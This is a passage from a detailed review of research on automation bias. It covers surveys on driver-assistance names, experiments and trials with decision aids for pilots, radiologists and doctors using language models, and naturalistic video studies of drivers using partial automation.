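In a static driving simulator, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust*, compared automation with 50%, 75% and 100% reliability. Higher reliability raised trust and lowered situation awareness. More trust in a more reliable system is reasonable, so rising trust scores after an update aren't a warning by themselves. They become one if the logs show that drivers are also checking less and the failures that remain are severe. (Whether failures arrive steadily or erratically matters too, as the complacency experiments found.)

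### Names, advertising and what owners believe

People form expectations of a driver assistance system before they use it. For *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed 2,005 American drivers by telephone in 2018 about what would be safe to do while a partial automation system was on. Interviewers named the system but did not name the carmaker or describe the system. InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports that 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", against 33% for "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise". Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, and 3% with the other systems.

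The answers were the opposite of how the systems were designed to be used. Super Cruise was designed for hands-free driving, while Insurance Journal (2019) quotes the IIHS president as saying that Tesla's manual clearly described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". The name "Autopilot" therefore seems to have moved opinion at least 15 percentage points in the wrong direction. However, some respondents will have known that Autopilot was Tesla's and may have based their answers on news reports or advertising. The survey was also of the general public, most of whom had never used any of these systems.

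IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 200 regular users of each of three systems. In the survey, 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise had the most overconfident users even though its name was the least misleading of the three in Teoh's survey.

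The two surveys used different questions, so their numbers can't be compared directly. But after a few months, regularly using a hands-free system may affect what owners think it can do more than its name does. Torque News reports that most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT owners were evenly split between the sexes. Because the owners differed, we can't tell from this survey how much of the 41-point gap came from the systems' design and how much from their buyers. All three systems have changed since 2022, so their current owners may answer differently.

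More recent evidence is weaker. The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety* reports an Economist Enterprise survey of over 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, published in July 2026. Thirty per cent named human misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two thirds believed advertising overstated what the systems could do.

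Brembo, an Italian brake maker, paid for the survey, and a maker of mechanical parts has an interest in a headline that blames drivers and electronics "rather than mechanical problems". The 30% were the largest single group, but most of the specialists did not choose that answer. The answers are also opinions. They show that people in the industry are worried about advertising, but an investigator arguing that an advertisement contributed to a crash still has to find out what that driver had seen and believed.

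### Remedies with evidence behind them

Stating an alarm's record as counts helps people understand it. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems like the alarm calculation above. The doctors worked out the chance of disease correctly in 10% of cases when the figures were percentages and in 46% when they were counts of patients. Even with counts, more than half the answers were wrong, so it is better for a manual to print the result, such as "of every 11 alarms, about one is real", than to give a hit rate and a false alarm rate and leave the user to calculate it.

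Telling people how reliable an aid is does not always change their behaviour. In a 2009 experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who learned how often a combat identification aid's warnings were right relied on it more appropriately. But when Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people how often the automation caught faults and how often it was correctly silent, participants' performance didn't improve. The information in the 2009 experiment may have worked better because a person who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right.

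Showing people how uncertain an aid is in each case has helped less than many designers expect. Sorkin and colleagues (1988), with only six participants, replaced a simple alarm with one that had four levels of likelihood. The new alarm helped only when people's other task was difficult. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a fairly accurate aid (d′ of 3) provided an estimate of its certainty with every judgement, but people used the aid so poorly that they did much worse than pairs of people working together.

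Giving people a quick way to check an alarm has better support. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), people who couldn't check ignored many alarms once most of them were false. People who could look at the underlying data ignored far fewer, even when checking took some effort. The benefit shrank when their other task became more demanding. Short also found a trend for raw data to help most when the forecast was less reliable. A hospital that can't avoid a high rate of false alarms should therefore put the patient's trace next to the alert, and shouldn't count on staff opening it during a busy shift.

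Letting people experience failures in training seems to work better than warning them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw some wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could be wrong, though they still checked less than they should have. Bainbridge's objection to staged failures, that operators stop trusting the system, applies mainly to failures during real work. In a simulator or on a test track, the trainer can explain each failure afterwards and show the conditions that cause it, so that trainees learn to distrust the camera in roadworks but still use it on the open motorway.

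## Testing whether a decision aid improves the operator's judgement

A decision aid can be more accurate than its users without making them more accurate, because they may ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Evaluators therefore need to test people using the aid as well as the aid itself.

### What to compare

A test needs three results on the same kind of cases: how well people do without the aid, how well the aid does alone, and how well people do with the aid. People working without the aid should keep whatever they use now, such as reference books, because taking those away makes the aid look more useful than it is. Comparing people with and without the aid shows whether it helps them. Comparing people who have the aid with the aid alone shows how much of its good advice they fail to use.

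The tester should then separate the cases the aid gets right from those it gets wrong. If it is right in a share r of cases,

change in accuracy = r × gain − (1 − r) × loss

The gain from a decision aid is how much more often people are right with it than without it when its advice is correct, and the loss is how much less often they are right when its advice is wrong or missing.

To calculate the loss, the tester also has to know what the aid would have advised in the unaided cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study that recorded this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on screen and some with the assistant running unseen. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same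 wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The estimated effect of seeing the wrong suggestion is therefore 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

With the assistant, doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. But the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up, and one of the paper's three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

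A good aid is seldom wrong, so testers usually add extra cases where it fails. This is a sensible way to measure the loss when the aid fails, but the overall accuracy in such a test is a poor guide to ordinary use until the tester recalculates it with the aid's real error rate.

### An aid that raised accuracy and caused new errors

In the best-known experiment on automation bias, eighty students did a simulated flying task (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*). They kept a target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, it missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges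 and map were always right.

Skitka, in *Automation*, the final report to NASA, gives the average scores.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Missed the event | 6 | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 (35%) | About 6 (100%) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

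(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other two unaided scores from the total. At the events the aid missed, any response counted as noticing the event.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions (commission errors). Of the 39 students analysed, one followed none of the six wrong instructions and nine followed all of them.

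In the 1999 paper, students with the aid did better than unaided students over all 100 events, but worse on the events the aid got wrong. The abstract's statement that the unaided students outperformed those with the aid is true only of the latter events. The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about six. If each error it causes does more than 1.8 times as much harm as each error it prevents, the aid does more harm than good, even though it raises average accuracy. Anyone deciding whether to approve the aid therefore needs to know how much harm each kind of error does, as well as how many there are.

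In this experiment, accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points when the aid was right and fell by about 52 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at every level of reliability, the aid would improve accuracy overall only if it was right in more than about 80% of cases. This is only a rough guide, because people adjust to an aid's record.

On average, the students thought the aid caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so overrating it doesn't explain why they followed it. Correcting people's beliefs about an aid's reliability may therefore do little to stop them following its mistakes.

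### Pilots, crews and controllers

Professionals make these errors too. In a simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998), 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the problems that the automation failed to report. When the automation gave a false engine fire warning, every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed a healthy engine.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice building up in flight. Some pilots had an aid that indicated whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and others had one that also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid recommended an action. This is further evidence for caution when an aid goes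 from analysing information to choosing the action.

Adding a second person didn't reduce errors in Skitka's next experiment, in which 48 students did the same task alone and 96 did it in pairs. On average, participants missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54% of its wrong instructions. A second person adds protection only if they check the instruments themselves. If both members of a pair had checked independently, they would together have missed only about 10% of the unannounced events. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, and they may have left the checking to the aid or to the pilot.

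Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, controllers detected conflicts better and their mental workload fell. In a second experiment, the aid failed to point out one conflict, and controllers were more likely to detect it when they worked without the aid. Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed it had looked less at the radar display. Thackray and Touchstone's students detected nearly as many of the conflicts an aid had missed as they did without an aid, but they had almost nothing else to do. Because Metzger and Parasuraman's aid missed only one conflict per controller, their experiment shows that the aid can do harm but doesn't provide enough data to estimate how often it will.

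### Can training prevent the bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The experiment with pairs supports them in part. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, did make fewer commission errors, following an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

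Later work suggests why training helps only partly. Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing an aid's failures changed people's behaviour more than experiencing its successes did. They also distinguished three ways people make commission errors: they may not check the advice, may check it but dismiss the contrary evidence, or may look at a contrary reading without taking it in. Training people to check more often addresses only the first of these.

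*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points on average.

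About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that a model's errors can still mislead doctors who have taken a good course. It can't show how much the course helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*. It also had no doctors working without the model, so it can't show whether an aid that was wrong half the time was worse than no aid.

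Parasuraman and Manzey were right that training cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate. Their conclusion does not mean that training is useless, but an approver should not accept a training course as the main protection against an aid's mistakes.

### Wrong suggestions to mammogram readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The ratings were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

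| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. When the suggested rating was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more often than either of the more experienced groups.

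The gap between the two columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, although people often describe it as the harm alone. The two effects can't be separated because no one rated the mammograms without a suggestion.

A University of Nottingham team led by Yan Chen compared mammogram readers' performance with and without AI in a study published in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers reviewed 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers without the tool and 39% with it. With the tool, the readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second in those cases, and for slightly less time.

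By contrast, readers did better with the tool on its false alarms. Of 14 healthy cases that the tool had marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The marks carried scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them before. Readers may also have improved because they were seeing the cases a second time, but that wouldn't explain why they found fewer of the cancers the tool missed. If the result holds, missed cancers are the tool's more dangerous errors, because readers can inspect and dismiss a false mark but have nothing to inspect when a mark is missing.

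### The Swedish screening trial

The results of the largest trial in actual screening look far more favourable. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women in Sweden. Half, chosen at random, had AI-supported screening, and the rest had the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, and the standard reading found 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

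The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that the software reduced their reading workload by 44%.

Cancers that appear between screenings ("interval cancers") are the best check on what a screening method misses. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial showed that the rate with AI support was at most 18% higher, within the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance.

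With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 versus 5.0), but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how much women benefited from the rise in sensitivity.

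### Why both results can be true

The most important difference is how often the aid was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their experiment, and the Nottingham team chose a set in which the tool missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%). At that rate, a drop of 32 percentage points in readers' sensitivity to the cancers the tool missed lowers overall sensitivity by about 11 points. If the tool missed only 10% of cancers, the same drop would lower overall sensitivity by about three points, and the tool would make up for it by helping readers find four more of every 100 cancers it marked.

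The Swedish software could also add something, because AI and radiologists miss different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish screenings. With the AI set to clear healthy women as often as the radiologists did, it picked up 1,156 of the cancers found at screening, and the radiologists picked up 1,252. But it also picked up 117 of the cancers that appeared later, compared with 39 for the radiologists. (The count of cancers found at screening favours the radiologists, since it was radiologists who found them.)

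The two groups of radiologists also had different tasks. Those in Dratsch's study had to choose an exact rating with a suggested answer in front of them. The Swedish radiologists had to decide whether to call a woman back for more tests, and they could inspect the areas the software had marked. The software also assigned a second reader to the mammograms most likely to show cancer.

These results don't rule out automation bias among the Swedish radiologists. Some may have missed cancers they would have found alone, just as Skitka's students made similar errors while their average score rose. To find out, the researchers would have to report separately how often radiologists found cancers that the software had scored low. The trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, so a clinic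 with junior readers should run its own test before expecting the same results.

### When people with AI beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

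A person and an AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who know more than the aid can often tell which suggestions to reject, but people who know less will sometimes overrule it when it is right. Results were also worse for decision tasks than for creative tasks such as writing, though far fewer experiments had studied creative tasks.

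The right comparison depends on whether the approver could let the aid decide alone. If a person must make the decision, the aid only has to improve on that person working alone. If the aid could decide alone and does better without the person, the approver should ask what the person contributes. However, the aid's score on its own can be misleading if the test gives it a tidy written summary that a person had to prepare.

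### Doctors and language models

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that doctors gained little from using GPT-4, although the model alone scored much higher than they did. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, and half of the doctors had GPT-4 as well as their usual references. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

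Sánchez suggests that the difference from mammography comes from how easy the advice is to check. A radiologist can look at a marked area in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

Doctors did gain from the chatbot in a second trial, which tested 92 of them on decisions about treatment and care. *Better Together* (2025), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, reports that doctors with the chatbot scored significantly higher and spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. Mild to moderate harm was possible in 3.7% of their answers, compared with 5.3% for doctors without it. The potential for severe harm was almost the same in both groups, so the higher average score again didn't mean fewer of the worst errors.

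Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, then tried to close the gap by changing how doctors worked with the model. Their version of GPT-4 analysed each case and listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. The 70 doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI's analysis came first, and 82% when it came second. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors using it.

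Even when doctors answered before seeing GPT-4's opinion, the opinion sometimes made their answers worse. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, so these percentages will be different now, but a tester can count the rises and falls in the same way for any model.

Evidence from real clinics is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had its material and those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor can still follow an occasional wrong suggestion without changing the general pattern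 of their notes.

### Remedies by measured effect

These results come from different tasks and scales, so the sizes can't be ranked against one another.

| Remedy | Compared with | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Showing advice after the doctor's first judgement (Everett and colleagues) | Showing it before | Score 3 points lower, not significant |
| Adding explanations (Vaccaro and colleagues) | AI advice without explanations | No significant effect on the combined result |
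| Showing a confidence rating and the model's past accuracy | Advice alone | Score 7.6 points higher |
| Using AI to sort mammograms and support readers (Gommers and colleagues) | Two radiologists without AI | 6.7 points more cancers found, 44% less reading |

Asking for a first judgement before showing the advice should keep people thinking for themselves. In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), this and other designs that forced people to think before accepting advice reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply adding explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least. Everett and colleagues found no such benefit, and doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI in that study was better than the doctors, so its influence usually helped.

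The doctors also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A designer who wants an independent second opinion should withhold the person's answer from the aid until the aid has produced its own.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker than their popularity suggests. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without helping a doctor tell right advice from wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation is more likely to help if it points to something the person can quickly check, such as a place on an image or a line in a test result.

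The confidence display has the best direct evidence, but it comes from only one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the display, which showed the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and rated each piece of advice red, amber or green. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

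The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so it gave these doctors new information as well as a new display. That may explain why it worked better than many earlier confidence displays. However, the researchers had planted the errors. Other models may be good at spotting planted errors but make the same mistakes that a model makes naturally. A hospital should test the lights on real errors and count how often they are green when the advice is wrong.

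A different approach is to use the aid as a separate reader instead of asking a person to judge its advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not sway their readings. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a conference of radiologists even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readings together did better than the usual two.

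An aid can also decide the clear cases alone. Sánchez describes a system that checks the eyes of people with diabetes for retinal disease without a specialist reviewing the result. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Nobody can be biased by advice they never see, but nobody will catch the aid's misses at that visit either. (The Swedish software never went this far, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.)

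Before letting an aid clear cases alone, the approver needs to follow up many of the cases the aid would have cleared. To show with 95% confidence that the aid misses disease in fewer than one in 10,000 cleared cases, a hospital would have to follow up about 30,000 of them and find no missed disease.

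## Measuring what drivers do with partial automation on the road

Researchers can't repeat a commute under the same conditions with and without partial automation, as a hospital can show the same doctors the same scans with and without an aid. Instead, they film drivers for weeks and compare driving with the system on to driving with it off. The video is good evidence of where drivers looked, but weaker evidence that the system made them look there, because the drivers chose when to switch it on.

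### From video to numbers

In a naturalistic study, cameras record the driver, the instrument panel and the road on every trip, with no researcher in the car. Coders can't watch thousands of hours of video, so they usually sample short clips. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, used clips of 10 or 15 seconds and classified every glance by where the driver was looking. Glances through the windscreen counted as on-road. Glances at the mirrors or instrument panel counted as off-road but related to driving, while glances at phones, passengers or the centre console counted as off-road and unrelated. Grouping all off-road glances together can make a driver who checks the mirrors look inattentive.

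| Measure | What coders count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time off the road | Share of time the driver looks away from the road ahead | Whether the driver took one long look or several short ones |
| Long glances | Share of glances over two seconds, or the longest glance | Short glances in quick succession |
| Clusters of glances | Runs of glances back and forth between the road and something else | A single long look |
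| Hands off the wheel | Time with neither hand on the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Secondary tasks | Share of time or of clips in which the driver does something else | How much attention the task takes, and daydreaming |
| Eye closure | Share of a minute with the eyes at least 80% closed | Tired drivers whose eyes are open, and anyone in sunglasses |

Suppose a driver reads a message on a phone in four glances of 1.5 seconds each, looking back at the road for 0.7 seconds between them. No glance at the phone reaches two seconds, but the driver spends 74% of that time looking at it. Researchers call this switching back and forth visual time-sharing. Morando, Victor and Dozza, in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, treat it as characteristic of an inattentive driver.

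Dunn and colleagues cite a 2006 study, from before partial automation, in which the risk of a crash or near-crash doubled once drivers' eyes had been off the road for more than two seconds in total. Later researchers often apply this two-second threshold to single glances instead of total time, and it may not hold for a car that steers itself.

No glance measure detects a driver who looks at a hazard and doesn't act, as happened on the Swedish test track.

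### Four weeks with a Volvo

John Gaspar and Cher Carney (2019) were among the first to link partial automation with long glances away from the road in ordinary driving. The IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then studied how behaviour changes as drivers get used to a system. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent a 2017 Volvo S90 to ten volunteers for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and the gap to the car ahead, and Pilot Assist, which adds continuous lane centring and requires hands on the wheel. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

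The best-known result, that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, comes from a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS added the correction after finding errors in the video coding and having all the Volvo footage recoded. The correction presents the figure as a comparison with the start of the month, but *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same drivers, gives about 17 as the comparison with driving by hand in the second fortnight. Compared with using Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, the odds were between nine and ten times as high.

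Both multipliers are based on very little driving. The usable video from the second fortnight contained about one hour of Pilot Assist across all ten people. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or roughly four minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the figure of 17 runs from 3 to 88. Hands-free driving probably increased, but the size of the increase is too uncertain to plan around.

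*Rinse and repeat* adds two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers around Boston. Group A drove before the software updates, group B after an update that kept lane centring engaged more continuously, and group C after a further update that made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent. The table shows the share of time on motorway-type roads at over 25 mph in which drivers did something that occupied their eyes or hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming. Each cell gives the figure for the first fortnight, then the second.

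| Group | Hours of Pilot Assist | Distracted, by hand | Distracted, cruise control alone | Distracted, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 7.6%, then 9.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 14.7%, then 16.3% | 7.4%, then 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 18.7%, then 17.9% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |

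The results for groups A and B fit the idea that people watch a new system carefully and then relax. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but for A and B this was true only in the second two weeks. Over the whole month, weighted by hours, both groups were distracted for about 11% of their time using Pilot Assist, compared with 14% (A) and 12% (B) of their time driving by hand.

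### Why one group was distracted from the start

Group C was distracted for about a third of its Pilot Assist time in both fortnights. The newer software may have contributed, but the researchers had also changed whom they recruited and how they introduced the car. Group C's drivers covered at least 100 miles a week on highways while commuting, and their introduction stressed the benefits of the systems, whereas groups A and B had heard more about the limits. The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the cause may be heavy exposure to the roads where the system works well.

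The difference in hours of use may be a simpler explanation, and it is compatible with theirs. The average group C driver used Pilot Assist for two hours in the first fortnight's video, while the average group A driver used it for 16 minutes in the whole month. Group C may also have begun cautiously and relaxed within days, which a comparison of fortnights couldn't show. Hours with the system on are therefore a better measure of familiarity than weeks of ownership.

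Group C also supplied 82% of all the Pilot Assist hours, so it is the study's best evidence on what frequent users do. But much of its distraction was mild, such as holding a phone, which occupies a hand but doesn't take the eyes off the road as typing does. Over all their driving, these nine people spent 9% of the time holding a phone and only 0.5% manipulating one.

### Cruise control alone, and with lane centring

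Adaptive cruise control alone had a much smaller effect. In group C's second fortnight, drivers were distracted for 17.9% of the time with cruise control and 18.7% when driving by hand, compared with 33.7% with Pilot Assist. Dunn and colleagues found the same contrast among people driving their own cars. With only cruise control on, drivers were doing something else in 52% of clips, compared with 53% of comparable clips with it off. With steering assistance on as well, they were doing something else in 58% of clips, compared with 47% of comparable clips.

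The likely reason is that a driver using cruise control still has to steer. If nobody steers, the car starts to leave its lane within seconds, which prompts the driver to look back at the road and keep a hand on the wheel. Lane centring removes that prompt by keeping the car in its lane.

The IIHS also lent ten people a Range Rover Evoque that had adaptive cruise control but no lane centring, and it later removed these drivers from the corrected Volvo analysis. *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) appears to report on them separately. Over four weeks, their overall odds of distraction rose more when they used cruise control than when they drove by hand. But their odds of manipulating a phone or taking both hands off the wheel rose only when they drove by hand. With ten drivers and mixed results, the study can't show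 that cruise control makes people more careless over time.

### Owners, borrowers and hours of use

Dunn and colleagues had recordings from two groups of drivers near Washington, DC. Thirty people drove their own cars for a year, and another 120 borrowed a car for four weeks. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* describes the project with borrowed cars. In the table, "on" means that cruise control and steering assistance were both on, and "off" means that the driver could have used them but didn't.

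| | Owners | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours with both systems on | 50 | 10 |
| Clips with a secondary task, on | 58% | 60% |
| Clips with a secondary task, off | 47% | 69% |
| Time looking off the road, on | 20.3% | 16.8% |
| Time looking off the road, off | 13.0% | 18.1% |

Owners were more distracted with the systems on than off. Borrowers were slightly less distracted with them on, though the difference in their time looking off the road was not statistically significant. Dunn and colleagues proposed that drivers go through a novelty phase, in which they test the system and don't yet trust it, and only later start to rely on it too much. On this view, the borrowers returned their cars before reaching that later stage.

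The borrowers had also been trained in detail on what the systems could do, and most owners probably hadn't. Several of the owners' cars steered themselves back only when they reached a lane line, which SAE International doesn't count as partial automation. The owners' Teslas centred themselves continuously, and their drivers did secondary tasks about as often with the systems on as off. But long glances at things unrelated to driving were more common in the Teslas than in the whole group of owners (9.3% of glances, compared with 6.7%).

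Tracking the same borrowers as their hours of use added up gives better evidence for a novelty phase. Klauer, Han and colleagues did this in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)* with the 82 borrowers who had used both systems for more than three hours in total. They divided the driving into the first three hours of use, the next five, and everything after that. High-risk tasks such as texting became more common from phase to phase when the systems were on, and less common when they were off. A four-week average, like the one in the table, does not show this change.

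Texting rose with the systems on but fell with them off, and the fall would not be expected if automation had simply made people careless. Drivers may have been saving their messages for when the car was steering, in which case their total texting may have hardly changed. Part of the pattern may also come from a change in the sample, since only heavy users contributed data after eight hours.

A carmaker can run the same analysis on its own cars. The warning sign is that, as drivers spend more hours using the system, they take more long glances away from the road or use their phones more while it is on. If the total across all driving also rises, drivers aren't just shifting their phone use from one part of the trip to another.

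### Glances around Autopilot

Comparing driving just before and after a switch between automated and manual control keeps the driver, the trip and the road nearly the same. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, examined 290 occasions when drivers on ordinary highway trips switched off Autopilot without an emergency. Off-road glances were longer while Autopilot was on. The most frequent and longest were glances down or at the centre console that were unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. Drivers also made fewer driving-related glances off the road, such as mirror checks. They didn't make up for the time spent looking away with longer looks at the road, which lasted about as long as in manual driving.

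Even this comparison is not entirely fair. People often switch off Autopilot because an exit or heavy traffic is coming up, and they would pay more attention then anyway.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), by the same team, used recordings of 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic to examine what drivers do when they switch on Autopilot. Immediately after they switched it on, glances down and at the centre console rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. These changes happened too fast for boredom or fatigue to be the cause. The owners may have relaxed out of habit as soon as the car took over, or switched on Autopilot because they already wanted to do something else, but the recordings can't distinguish between these explanations.

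### Who chose to switch it on?

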